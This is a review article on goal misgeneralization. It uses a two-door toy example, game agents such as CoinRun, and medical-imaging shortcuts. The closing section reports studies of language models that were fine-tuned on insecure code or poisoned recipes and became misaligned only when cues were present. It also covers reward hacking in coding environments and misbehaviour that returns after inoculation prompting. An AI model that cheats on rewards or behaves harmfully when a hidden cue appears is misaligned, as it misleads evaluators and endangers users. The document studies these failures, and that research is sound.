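# When learned objectives depend on incidental constants of the training environment

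## What it means for a learned objective to rest on a training constant

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns behaviour through trial and reward. It receives observations from its environment, the world outside it, and takes actions that affect that environment. The environment also returns a number, called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, to increase the total reward. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. The designers choose the reward and the training situations, but they don't write the policy.

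A policy can earn full reward in training and still pursue an objective its designers didn't intend. This can happen when some feature of the training environment never changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant" led to the same bookings. Once the pandemic starts, Alice prefers video calls, but an assistant that learned the restaurant objective keeps reserving tables.

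A training constant is a feature, or a relation between features, that has the same value throughout training but can differ at deployment, when the system goes into use. The absence of a pandemic was one. Shah and colleagues mention others, including the absence of a major world war and the fact that quantum computers have not replaced classical ones, but nobody could list them all.

Researchers face a related problem when they apply the result of a medical trial in one city to another. Transportability theory, a branch of causal inference, gives conditions under which a finding from a source environment also holds in a target environment. For a trained policy, the source is the training environment and the target is wherever the policy is deployed. Before asking whether we can use the theory to show that an objective rests on a training constant, we need to know what "rests on" means. A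 very small example shows that it can mean several things.

### The two-door room

A robot stands in a room with two doors and may open one. It sees a parcel behind one of the doors and a lamp over one of them. The reward is 1 for opening the parcel's door and 0 otherwise. Someone prepares the room by putting the parcel behind the left or right door, equally often, and then hanging the lamp. In training, the lamp always hangs over the parcel's door, and the floor is always grey.

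Consider three policies that training might produce:

- The parcel policy opens the door with the parcel behind it.
- The lamp policy opens the door under the lamp.
- The floor policy opens the parcel's door if the floor is grey, and otherwise picks a door at random.

All three open the parcel's door in every training room, so all three score 1.0. More rooms of the same kind would not distinguish them.

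At deployment the lamp hangs over the parcel's door in 60% of rooms, and the floor is grey in 70%. The parcel policy still scores 1.0. The lamp policy is right exactly when the lamp is right, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The floor policy is right in every grey room and in half of the others, which gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the lamp and the floor vary independently, the rooms divide up like this:

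| Kind of room | Share at deployment | Parcel policy | Lamp policy | Floor policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp right, floor grey | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp wrong, floor grey | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp right, other floor | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lamp wrong, other floor | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

The averages would be the same even if the lamp and floor were not independent, because the floor doesn't affect the lamp policy's score and the lamp doesn't affect the floor policy's.

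Every training room belongs to the top row. The parcel's side, the lamp's side and whether the floor is grey give eight possible situations. The support of the training distribution, meaning the set of values that occur with positive probability, contains only two of them. In both, the floor is grey and the parcel and lamp are on the same side. (Causal inference usually assumes positivity, meaning that every relevant target value also occurs in the source, and the room violates this assumption.) A deterministic policy chooses one of two doors in each of the eight situations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such policies. The training reward determines the choice in two situations but not in the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 different policies all score 1.0.

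The floor is an obvious constant because it was always grey. The relation between the lamp and the parcel was also constant, but this is easier to miss because both objects changed position, each appearing on the left in half the training rooms and on the right in the other half. An engineer who checked each feature separately would find nothing wrong, yet the lamp and parcel were always at the same door. We can express this as a variable, agreement, which equals 1 when they are at the same door and 0 when they are not. Agreement was 1 in every training room. Any perfect correlation can be turned into a constant in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built such a correlation into the video game CoinRun by always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the training levels.

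"Open the parcel's door" is the intended objective in this room. "Open the door under the lamp" is a proxy objective, meaning a different objective that earned the same reward in training. A room where the lamp is wrong is a distinguishing situation, because the two objectives require different behaviour there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) points out that training gives no signal against the proxy where every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective, as in the other rooms. The paper describes a change of environment by two numbers, the share of distinguishing situations in training and the share at deployment. For the lamp these are 0 and 0.4. A training share slightly above 0 may make no difference. If the lamp were wrong in one training room in a thousand, the lamp policy would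 still score 0.999, and a training run that stops just short of the best possible score could leave it in place.

### Causal diagrams and interventions

So far, the description of the room gives only frequencies. To reason about what happens when somebody changes the room, we also need to know which variables set which others. A causal diagram is a graph that shows this, with an arrow from each variable to those whose values it directly helps set. In the two-door room, an arrow runs from the parcel's position to the lamp's, because the person with the lamp looks at where the parcel is. Arrows run from the parcel, lamp and floor to the robot's choice of door, because the policy receives all three as inputs. The parcel and the chosen door both have arrows to the reward.

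Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat the arrows into a variable as representing a mechanism, a process that determines the variable's value and stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. Missing arrows are as informative as the ones present. The absence of an arrow from the lamp to the reward is a factual claim that moving the lamp does not change the reward if the parcel and the opened door stay as they are.

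An intervention, written do(lamp = left), replaces the mechanism that sets the lamp with the constant "left" and leaves all other mechanisms alone. Observing the lamp on the left in an ordinary training room means that the parcel is on the left with probability 1, but if somebody hangs the lamp there regardless of the parcel, that probability is 0.5, and the lamp policy also scores 0.5.

An intervention can change a variable's distribution without fixing the variable at one value. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent any shift between training and deployment as an intervention that gives some variables new conditional distributions. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. When the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day, the mechanism behind that measurement changes,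 but the weather behaves as before. Deployment in the two-door room changes two mechanisms. In training, the lamp is always over the parcel's door and the floor is always grey, while in deployment these hold with probability 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. The placing of the parcel, the reward and the policy stay the same.

### Failing to ignore and failing to track

The floor policy fails to ignore the floor's colour, which should not matter. If a grey room with the parcel on the left is given a blue floor, the left door is still correct, but the policy now chooses at random. The lamp policy fails to track the parcel's position, which determines the correct door. If the parcel and lamp are both on the left and only the parcel moves, the correct door changes, but the policy still opens the left one.

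*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) draws this distinction for image classifiers by comparing them with an oracle, a judge who always gives the right label. A classifier is too sensitive if a change to the image alters its label but not the oracle's, and too invariant if the change alters the oracle's label but not its own. Most earlier research had looked for excess sensitivity. Using networks that they could run backwards, Jacobsen and colleagues changed the visible content of almost any image in two standard collections without changing the classifier's output. They partly blame the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using every relevant feature when a few already predict the label. Similarly, a policy that follows the lamp in training gains nothing by also following the parcel.

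Each label describes a policy in relation to a feature, and a single mistake can fit both. Suppose the parcel is on the left and the lamp is on the right. Compared with a room where both are on the left, the lamp has moved, and the lamp policy has failed to ignore the change. Compared with a room where both are on the right, the parcel has moved, and the policy has failed to track it. The distinction is still useful for designing tests, because repainting the floor in any number of colours will expose the floor policy but never the lamp policy.

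Sometimes the agent itself makes the relation constant. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze that shows a green or purple signal only at the starting point. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal of the matching colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. Once an agent has settled on one short path for green and another for purple, it can choose the correct goal from its location, without remembering the signal. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, so that agents slid from one path to the other. Average reward fell because the agents had stopped tracking the signal and could no longer pick the right goal. The constant relation between location and signal came from the agents' own habits rather than the maze's design, so inspecting the design would not have revealed it.

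### Two senses of "depends on"

"The policy depends on the floor colour" can mean that the policy behaves differently when the floor colour changes. It can also mean that training would have produced a different policy if the floor colour had varied during training. We call the first dependence in behaviour and the second dependence through training.

The distinction comes from causal models of games. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions that come after the players have selected their policies from those that come before, when the players can still adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice sends it the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right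 therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left finds it with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, a mouse that learns over many rounds in the changed world switches to the left and again finds the cheese with probability 0.7, while a mouse with a frozen rule keeps choosing right and finds it with probability 0.3.

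Most trained policies resemble the frozen mouse. Kenton and colleagues observe that a learned policy generally will not adapt when the effects of its actions change, although training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy.

In the two-door room the floor policy depends on floor colour in both senses. A blue floor changes what it does. And if training had included blue floors, random choice would have cost it half a point per blue room on average, so training would have had a reason to get rid of it. (Whether training would in fact have done so is a matter of how the algorithm searches, which the reward alone does not determine.)

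The lamp policy depends on the agreement between lamp and parcel, but only through training. If they had disagreed in any training room, the policy would have scored below 1.0. At deployment, moving the parcel away from the lamp doesn't change which door the policy opens, so a tester who looks for a change in behaviour when the constant breaks will see none. A policy can also depend on a constant in its behaviour but not through training, which is usually harmless. For example, a robot that always opens the parcel's door but uses its left gripper on blue floors behaves differently when the floor colour changes, but training on varied floors would have given no reason to change the policy.

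We can test for dependence in behaviour by changing a room and watching the finished policy, but testing for dependence through training requires a second training run in a changed environment, or an argument about what such a run would produce. This is more complicated for large models. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that frontier systems go through several stages, from pre-training on data to reinforcement learning from human feedback and against verifiable rewards. For these systems, "if the feature had varied" has a definite meaning only if we specify the stage in which it would have varied.

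The reward and the diagram are not enough to establish dependence without an experiment. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) defines a similar notion, the response incentive, which a variable has if every optimal policy must change its decision under some intervention on that variable. In the training room, only the parcel has a response incentive. The lamp and the floor have none, since the parcel policy is optimal and ignores both. But this only guarantees that some optimal policy ignores them, and the lamp policy, which is just as optimal in training, follows the lamp.

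The result for the parcel is also weaker than it looks. In training, the lamp's position follows the parcel's, so if someone moves the parcel before the lamp goes up, the lamp's position changes too and the lamp policy switches to the correct door. By this definition the policy does respond to the parcel, but it does so through the lamp, and the response disappears when the lamp's position is determined some other way.

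### Goal misgeneralization, wrong rewards and lost competence

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations. Two other failures can produce very similar behavior.

A wrong reward, which the literature calls specification gaming or goal misspecification, is a different fault. Suppose the designers had rewarded the robot for opening the door under the lamp, thinking this was equivalent to what they wanted. Every number from training would be identical, and the lamp policy would again score 0.6 by the designers' real standard. But the policy would now be doing what the reward specifies, and the designers should correct the reward. To tell the two faults apart, one asks what the reward would have been in a distinguishing situation. That is easy when the reward is a formula. When the reward comes from human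 raters, the answer depends on judgements that nobody made, and there may be no clear answer. The two faults can also occur together, because designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly even from that (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

A policy that fails in a new environment may have lost competence, meaning that it no longer does anything sensible, or its goal may have misgeneralized. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by comparing two explanations of the policy's behaviour at deployment, one that treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function and one that treats it as a device running a fixed rule without any objective. They call a failure goal misgeneralization when the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable on average. Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement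 learning and also require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Provisionally, they count a system as capable of a task if it can perform well after a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so the network need not contain any representation of a goal.

The lamp policy fits this definition, provided that a little tuning would get it to follow the parcel. It opens doors without error, and its behaviour is perfect for the objective "open the door under the lamp". The floor policy is harder to classify. Its random choices on blue floors look like lost competence, but a robot might also choose at random there if its objective were "open the parcel's door on grey floors" and it were indifferent between doors in all other rooms. If tuning quickly restored its performance on blue floors, that would show that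 it had kept the ability to find the parcel. Whether it then has a conditional objective depends partly on what one is willing to call an objective. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task that the system performs nearly optimally in the new setting. The floor policy performs no such task on blue floors, so loss of competence is the more natural description.

Whether a failure is one of competence or of goal misgeneralization affects what one should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that, if a policy plans with an internal model of the world, better predictions would probably reduce failures of competence but could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the policy would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. Similarly, in the 40% of rooms where the lamp is wrong, a steadier arm would only make the robot open the wrong door more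 reliably. The lamp policy scores 0 in those rooms, while a coin toss would score 0.5.

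## Recorded cases in game-playing agents, classifiers and language models

The two-door room is a made-up example, but researchers have found the same pattern in trained systems. The pattern is easiest to see in games, where an experimenter can keep one feature fixed during training, then change it and watch what the agent does.

### CoinRun, two mazes, and keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to show goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, a suite in which a program generates the levels. Because the levels vary, an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and has to learn general skills, such as getting past obstacles. The agents received the screen's pixels as input and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

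In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin", "go to the wall" and "keep moving right" all earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end.

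That result doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply to the right. To find out, the experimenters built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The training method uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical level with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Because the coin's position was fixed during training, at least three objectives (reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right) fit the reward equally well, and the actor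 and the critic learned different ones.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with another training algorithm and ten random seeds. They also made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. The agent clearly fails to track the coin, picking up a displaced one only when it happens to lie on the agent's route. The follow-up study *CoinRun* (2023) retrained the standard agent and reproduced the failure. It also describes a second agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward there and did pursue the coin.

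The first maze task replaces the coin with a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. Going to the corner therefore earned the same reward as seeking the cheese. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese to random positions, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In further runs, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the agent still relied on location unless that region was quite large.

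Of these tasks, the cheese maze gives the best reason to say the agent has a goal. Each maze has different walls, so the agent has to find a new route to the same place, and it does. In CoinRun, no particular state of the game would count as having achieved "move right". The agent is competent enough to dodge monsters on the way, but it could equally be following a fixed rule, "go right and stay alive".

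In the second maze task, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. No training maze contained a yellow gem or a red line, so seeking yellow objects and seeking lines earned the same reward. The test mazes contained both. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there). Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, which can't be determined from the training reward. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines, but the same behaviour would have satisfied a designer who wanted yellow objects.

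In the keys-and-chests task, the incidental constant was the ratio of keys to chests. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, and it uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, an agent can open at most three chests, and it does so by collecting and using every key. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, and collecting them only delays the reward.

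The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many it is carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Gathering keys from all over a maze looks like the pursuit of an outcome, but trying to reach the pictures suggests that the policy was partly reacting to the look of a key, whether or not the key could be picked up. "Shortcut" is the better word for that part of its behaviour.

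### Following a partner, and other cases from Shah and colleagues

One of Shah and colleagues' cases is an agent that another team had trained to learn from others, an ability known as cultural transmission. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It earns a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for a wrong one, and its input includes its past reward. In training, a partner bot was sometimes present. The bot always visited the spheres in the right order and left at a random point in the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

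In training, the partner reliably visited the spheres in the right order, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" led to the same path whenever the partner was present. Shah and colleagues then introduced an "anti-expert", a partner that always goes to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it from one penalty to the next and, over 100 random seeds, did far worse than a random policy. As a comparison, they flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent then lost competence, getting stuck near the edge of the map and doing nothing coherent.

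Following the partner can fairly be called a goal, because the agent has to steer around obstacles to follow a moving target. The agent also had a way of knowing that following this partner was a mistake, since it received a negative reward at each wrong sphere and could have responded by exploring. It may not have done so because an agent following a correct partner gets few penalties, so training gave it little practice in abandoning a partner because of them.

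An agent can itself remove a condition that was constant during training. In Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14 × 14 grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so always preferring shields to apples worked about as well as preferring shields only while there were monsters. In 200-step test episodes, the agents often destroyed every monster, which made shields useless. The agents trained on 25-step episodes still collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They did not ignore apples altogether, so their behaviour fell between the two objectives. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters,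 and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

Monsters were almost always present in the short episodes. These episodes still contained enough information to tell the objectives apart, since the agents ate some apples and never received reward for picking up a shield. But the wrong objective reduced reward too little for training to remove it.

An agent's lack of skill can also keep a feature of its environment constant, as in the Tree Gridworld. The agent learns continually and earns reward by chopping down trees, and new trees appear faster when more are standing. At first it chopped so badly that the grid usually held all ten trees, so chopping better served both the goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.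 When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent cut down every tree and could not recover because no new ones grew.

Shah and colleagues give an example without reinforcement learning, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit all ten dialogues. They then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. The model generalized correctly to one and three unknowns. With no unknowns, it asked redundant questions, such as the value of 6 in "6 + 2", although the prompt said that the computer asks for the values of unknown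 variables.

Shah and colleagues describe the model's goal as querying the user at least once before answering, though this behavior seems more like a shortcut than a goal. The model adjusted the number of its questions to the number of unknowns, but the redundant question looks like a copied step in a pattern. Nothing suggests that the model would find another way to ask a question if this one were blocked.

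Shah and colleagues include a second language model, InstructGPT, only as a possible example. OpenAI had tuned it with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the training questions were mostly innocent, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same reward as "give an informative answer to harmless questions". But the raters were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that ratings of such answers were noisy.

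### The objection that these cases were built to fail

In most of these experiments, the designer knew which feature would change. A critic can fairly object that finding an environment where an agent fails, after searching for one, is little evidence of how often agents fail elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues largely accept this. They write that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, and that such examples are poor evidence of how likely it is in practice. They reply that two cases, the partner-following agent and InstructGPT, turned up in systems that other people had built for other purposes. However, they couldn't classify one of these two cases, so their reply rests mainly on the other. They also suggest a study to estimate what fraction of the features held fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when someone varies them.

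Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy objective that later diverges from the intended one. They think almost every real task meets both conditions, but that this doesn't guarantee the agent will learn the proxy. For their own experiments, they consider it enough to show that a plausible proxy exists.

Experiments designed to produce this failure don't show how often it occurs, but their design contributed less to the results than this objection suggests. Shah and colleagues describe the coin's position on the right as CoinRun's default, so the constant was already in the game and only the test levels had to be invented. Keeping the cheese in the corner during training made reaching the cheese and reaching the corner equally good objectives, but it didn't force the agent to learn the second. Brown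 and Young have since varied training more systematically, with over 100 sequences of tasks. In some cases outside games, nobody arranged the constant.

### Hospitals and scanners in medical imaging

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They tested the networks on new patients from both hospitals and on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana, where the rate was 1.0%.

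The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

The figures for each training hospital alone explain much of this gap. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital. The combined figure was higher because it included comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Most of the sick patients were at Mount Sinai and most of the healthy ones at the NIH, so a model that can identify an image's hospital gets most of those comparisons right. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital reached 0.861.

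Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of both the NIH and the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital from most parts of an image. In a sample of NIH X-rays, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough for at least 95% certainty.

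To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only how the cases were split between the hospitals varied. The column for ranking by hospital alone can be calculated from the rates. In the first group, for example, 99% of the sick patients are at Mount Sinai and about 52.6% of the healthy ones are at the NIH, and the AUC is the average of these two figures, 0.76.

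| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Ranking by hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did as well on the Indiana images as on the internal test images. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored internally, but its Indiana scores did not improve. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. The internal scores are based on more cases, and they rise clearly as the rates become unequal in either direction.

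Training favoured the shortcut in this case, unlike in the two-door room, where the parcel policy already scores 1.0 and a policy that also follows the lamp gains nothing. An X-ray often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, and the hospital then provides extra information about the label. A network that looked only at the lungs would therefore have scored lower in training than one that also recognised the hospital. The disease rate at each hospital stayed fixed throughout training.

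This network is better described as having learned a shortcut than as having the misgeneralized goal "detect hospital", which is how Shah and colleagues list it. Within a single hospital, a model that detected only the hospital would score 0.5, but this one scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai, so it was also using signs of disease. It also takes no actions. It gives each image a score, and there is no outcome that it could pursue by different means.

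Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on X-rays in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice with 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and a large set of negative images from the NIH. Because source and disease matched in every training image, a network could score perfectly on them by recognising either one. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

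DeGrave and colleagues also intervened on individual images. X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side is left or right, and its style differed between the two sources. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and moved more than after swaps of random patches of the same size, so the network's output depended on the marker. They also warn that testing at new hospitals can miss a shortcut. Patient positioning, for instance, correlated with the disease in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on it in one would have kept some of its accuracy when tested on the other.

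The same problem arises in pathology. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive of tissue images, draws on more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code predicts the disease perfectly. Many researchers now start from pathology foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on tissue images for others to adapt. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an evaluation of ten such models, where the medical centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found none that was robust on all samples. The loss of accuracy in practice can be moderate. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a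 study of soft-tissue tumours, the best models lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions, and adding a few externally stained slides to the classifier's training recovered much of it.

The most recent study, *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, November 2026), shows how an unnoticed processing error can create a shortcut. It used 460 liver scans from three MRI scanners to predict the stage of scarring. One model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. When trained on data from all three scanners, it detected cirrhosis on the third scanner with an AUC of 0.726. When trained on only the first two, its AUC on the third was 0.171, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

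A score that low means the forest had learned a rule that was backwards on the third scanner. Pritha and colleagues traced it to a fault in their software, which had cropped 115 images in the wrong place, leaving no liver in the crop and setting most of the measurements to zero. On the first two scanners, 74 of the 93 affected patients (80%) had cirrhosis, compared with 52% of all patients there. On the third scanner, none of the 22 affected patients had it. A forest trained on the first two could therefore learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. After the repair, the two AUCs were 0.568 and 0.519. The error had inflated the original 0.726, and standard testing had missed this because it mixes patients from all scanners. The association was far from constant, at 80%, but it was strong enough to mislead the forest.

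Pritha and colleagues also tested whether a model that encodes the scanner must rely on it. They could identify the scanner from every internal representation they examined, with AUCs from 0.857 to 0.998. Across 13 representations, however, the strength of this signal did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner. They repeated the analysis on tissue images from four hospitals and adjusted the features until a simple classifier could no longer identify the hospital. Accuracy at unseen hospitals did not improve, and for one model, Phikon, the AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.929. Showing that a network encodes a site therefore does not show that its decisions depend on that site. The liver results come from a single dataset with only 73 patients on the third scanner, and data from that scanner had already influenced some of the models' design choices.

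### Language models and the context of training

In a newer set of cases, behavior that a language model learned in one context appears or disappears depending on features of the prompt. These cases start from a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a small dataset) to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

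Developers have proposed several remedies, including mixing the harmful examples with good ones and training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models treated in these ways pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The rules "cause harm in fish recipes" and "cause harm whenever the subject is fish or the sea" fit these data equally well. The researchers then asked pairs of questions unrelated to cooking, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without "in the maritime industry". A GPT-4o model trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. It gave misaligned answers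 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

The effect was larger with code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations in which the assistant was helpful and harmless, so the assistant behaved harmfully on every coding request and nowhere else. They then asked ordinary questions, either plainly or with an instruction to put the answer inside a Python template, which looks like the coding data. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the template produced misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without the template, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively in every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. The fine-tuning data contained no ordinary questions in a coding format, just as no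 training room had the lamp and the parcel at different doors.

These two experiments do not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training signal, because the experimenters deliberately trained the models on harmful examples. The word "goal" is also hard to justify, because the evidence consists of separate answers, most of which were not misaligned even with the cue present. A topic or format that should have made no difference affected the models' answers. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional personas" for the different characters that a model adopts depending on cues in the prompt. This term describes the behaviour without implying that the model has a goal.

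A third experiment comes closer to the definition. Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The second-stage examples were all correct and all chat, so "behave well" and "behave well in ordinary chat" fit them equally well. Afterwards the models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. If we treat the second stage as the training, the training signal was correct and the incidental constant was the absence of code. But the misaligned behavior was left over from the first stage, and the second stage failed to remove it rather than producing a new objective.

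In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic saw something similar in a research experiment that used the company's production reinforcement learning environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), who set out to reproduce the main finding, summarise it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*: models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in these environments also became misaligned elsewhere. The reward was wrong here, since cheating earned points. But Dubiński and colleagues note that after MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model further with human feedback, its misalignment persisted only in some contexts. This matches the pattern in the third experiment, although here too the misalignment began with conduct that the reward had encouraged.

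Anthropic has also used a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add a statement to the prompt that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, for example that cheating is allowed on this task. They omit the statement when the model is in use, hoping that the behaviour won't appear without it. The statement is a constant that the developers introduce on purpose, and the remedy works only if the bad behaviour depends on it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour did depend on the statement, but much less specifically than intended. The models behaved well on standard tests without the statement, but misbehaved again when given innocent prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. This effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, but it did not disappear.

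*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines why some prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour than others. It compares the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt, with those produced by the original statement. Prompts with more similar activations revived the behaviour more strongly, and this similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the wording alone.

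## Which objective training selects when several fit equally well

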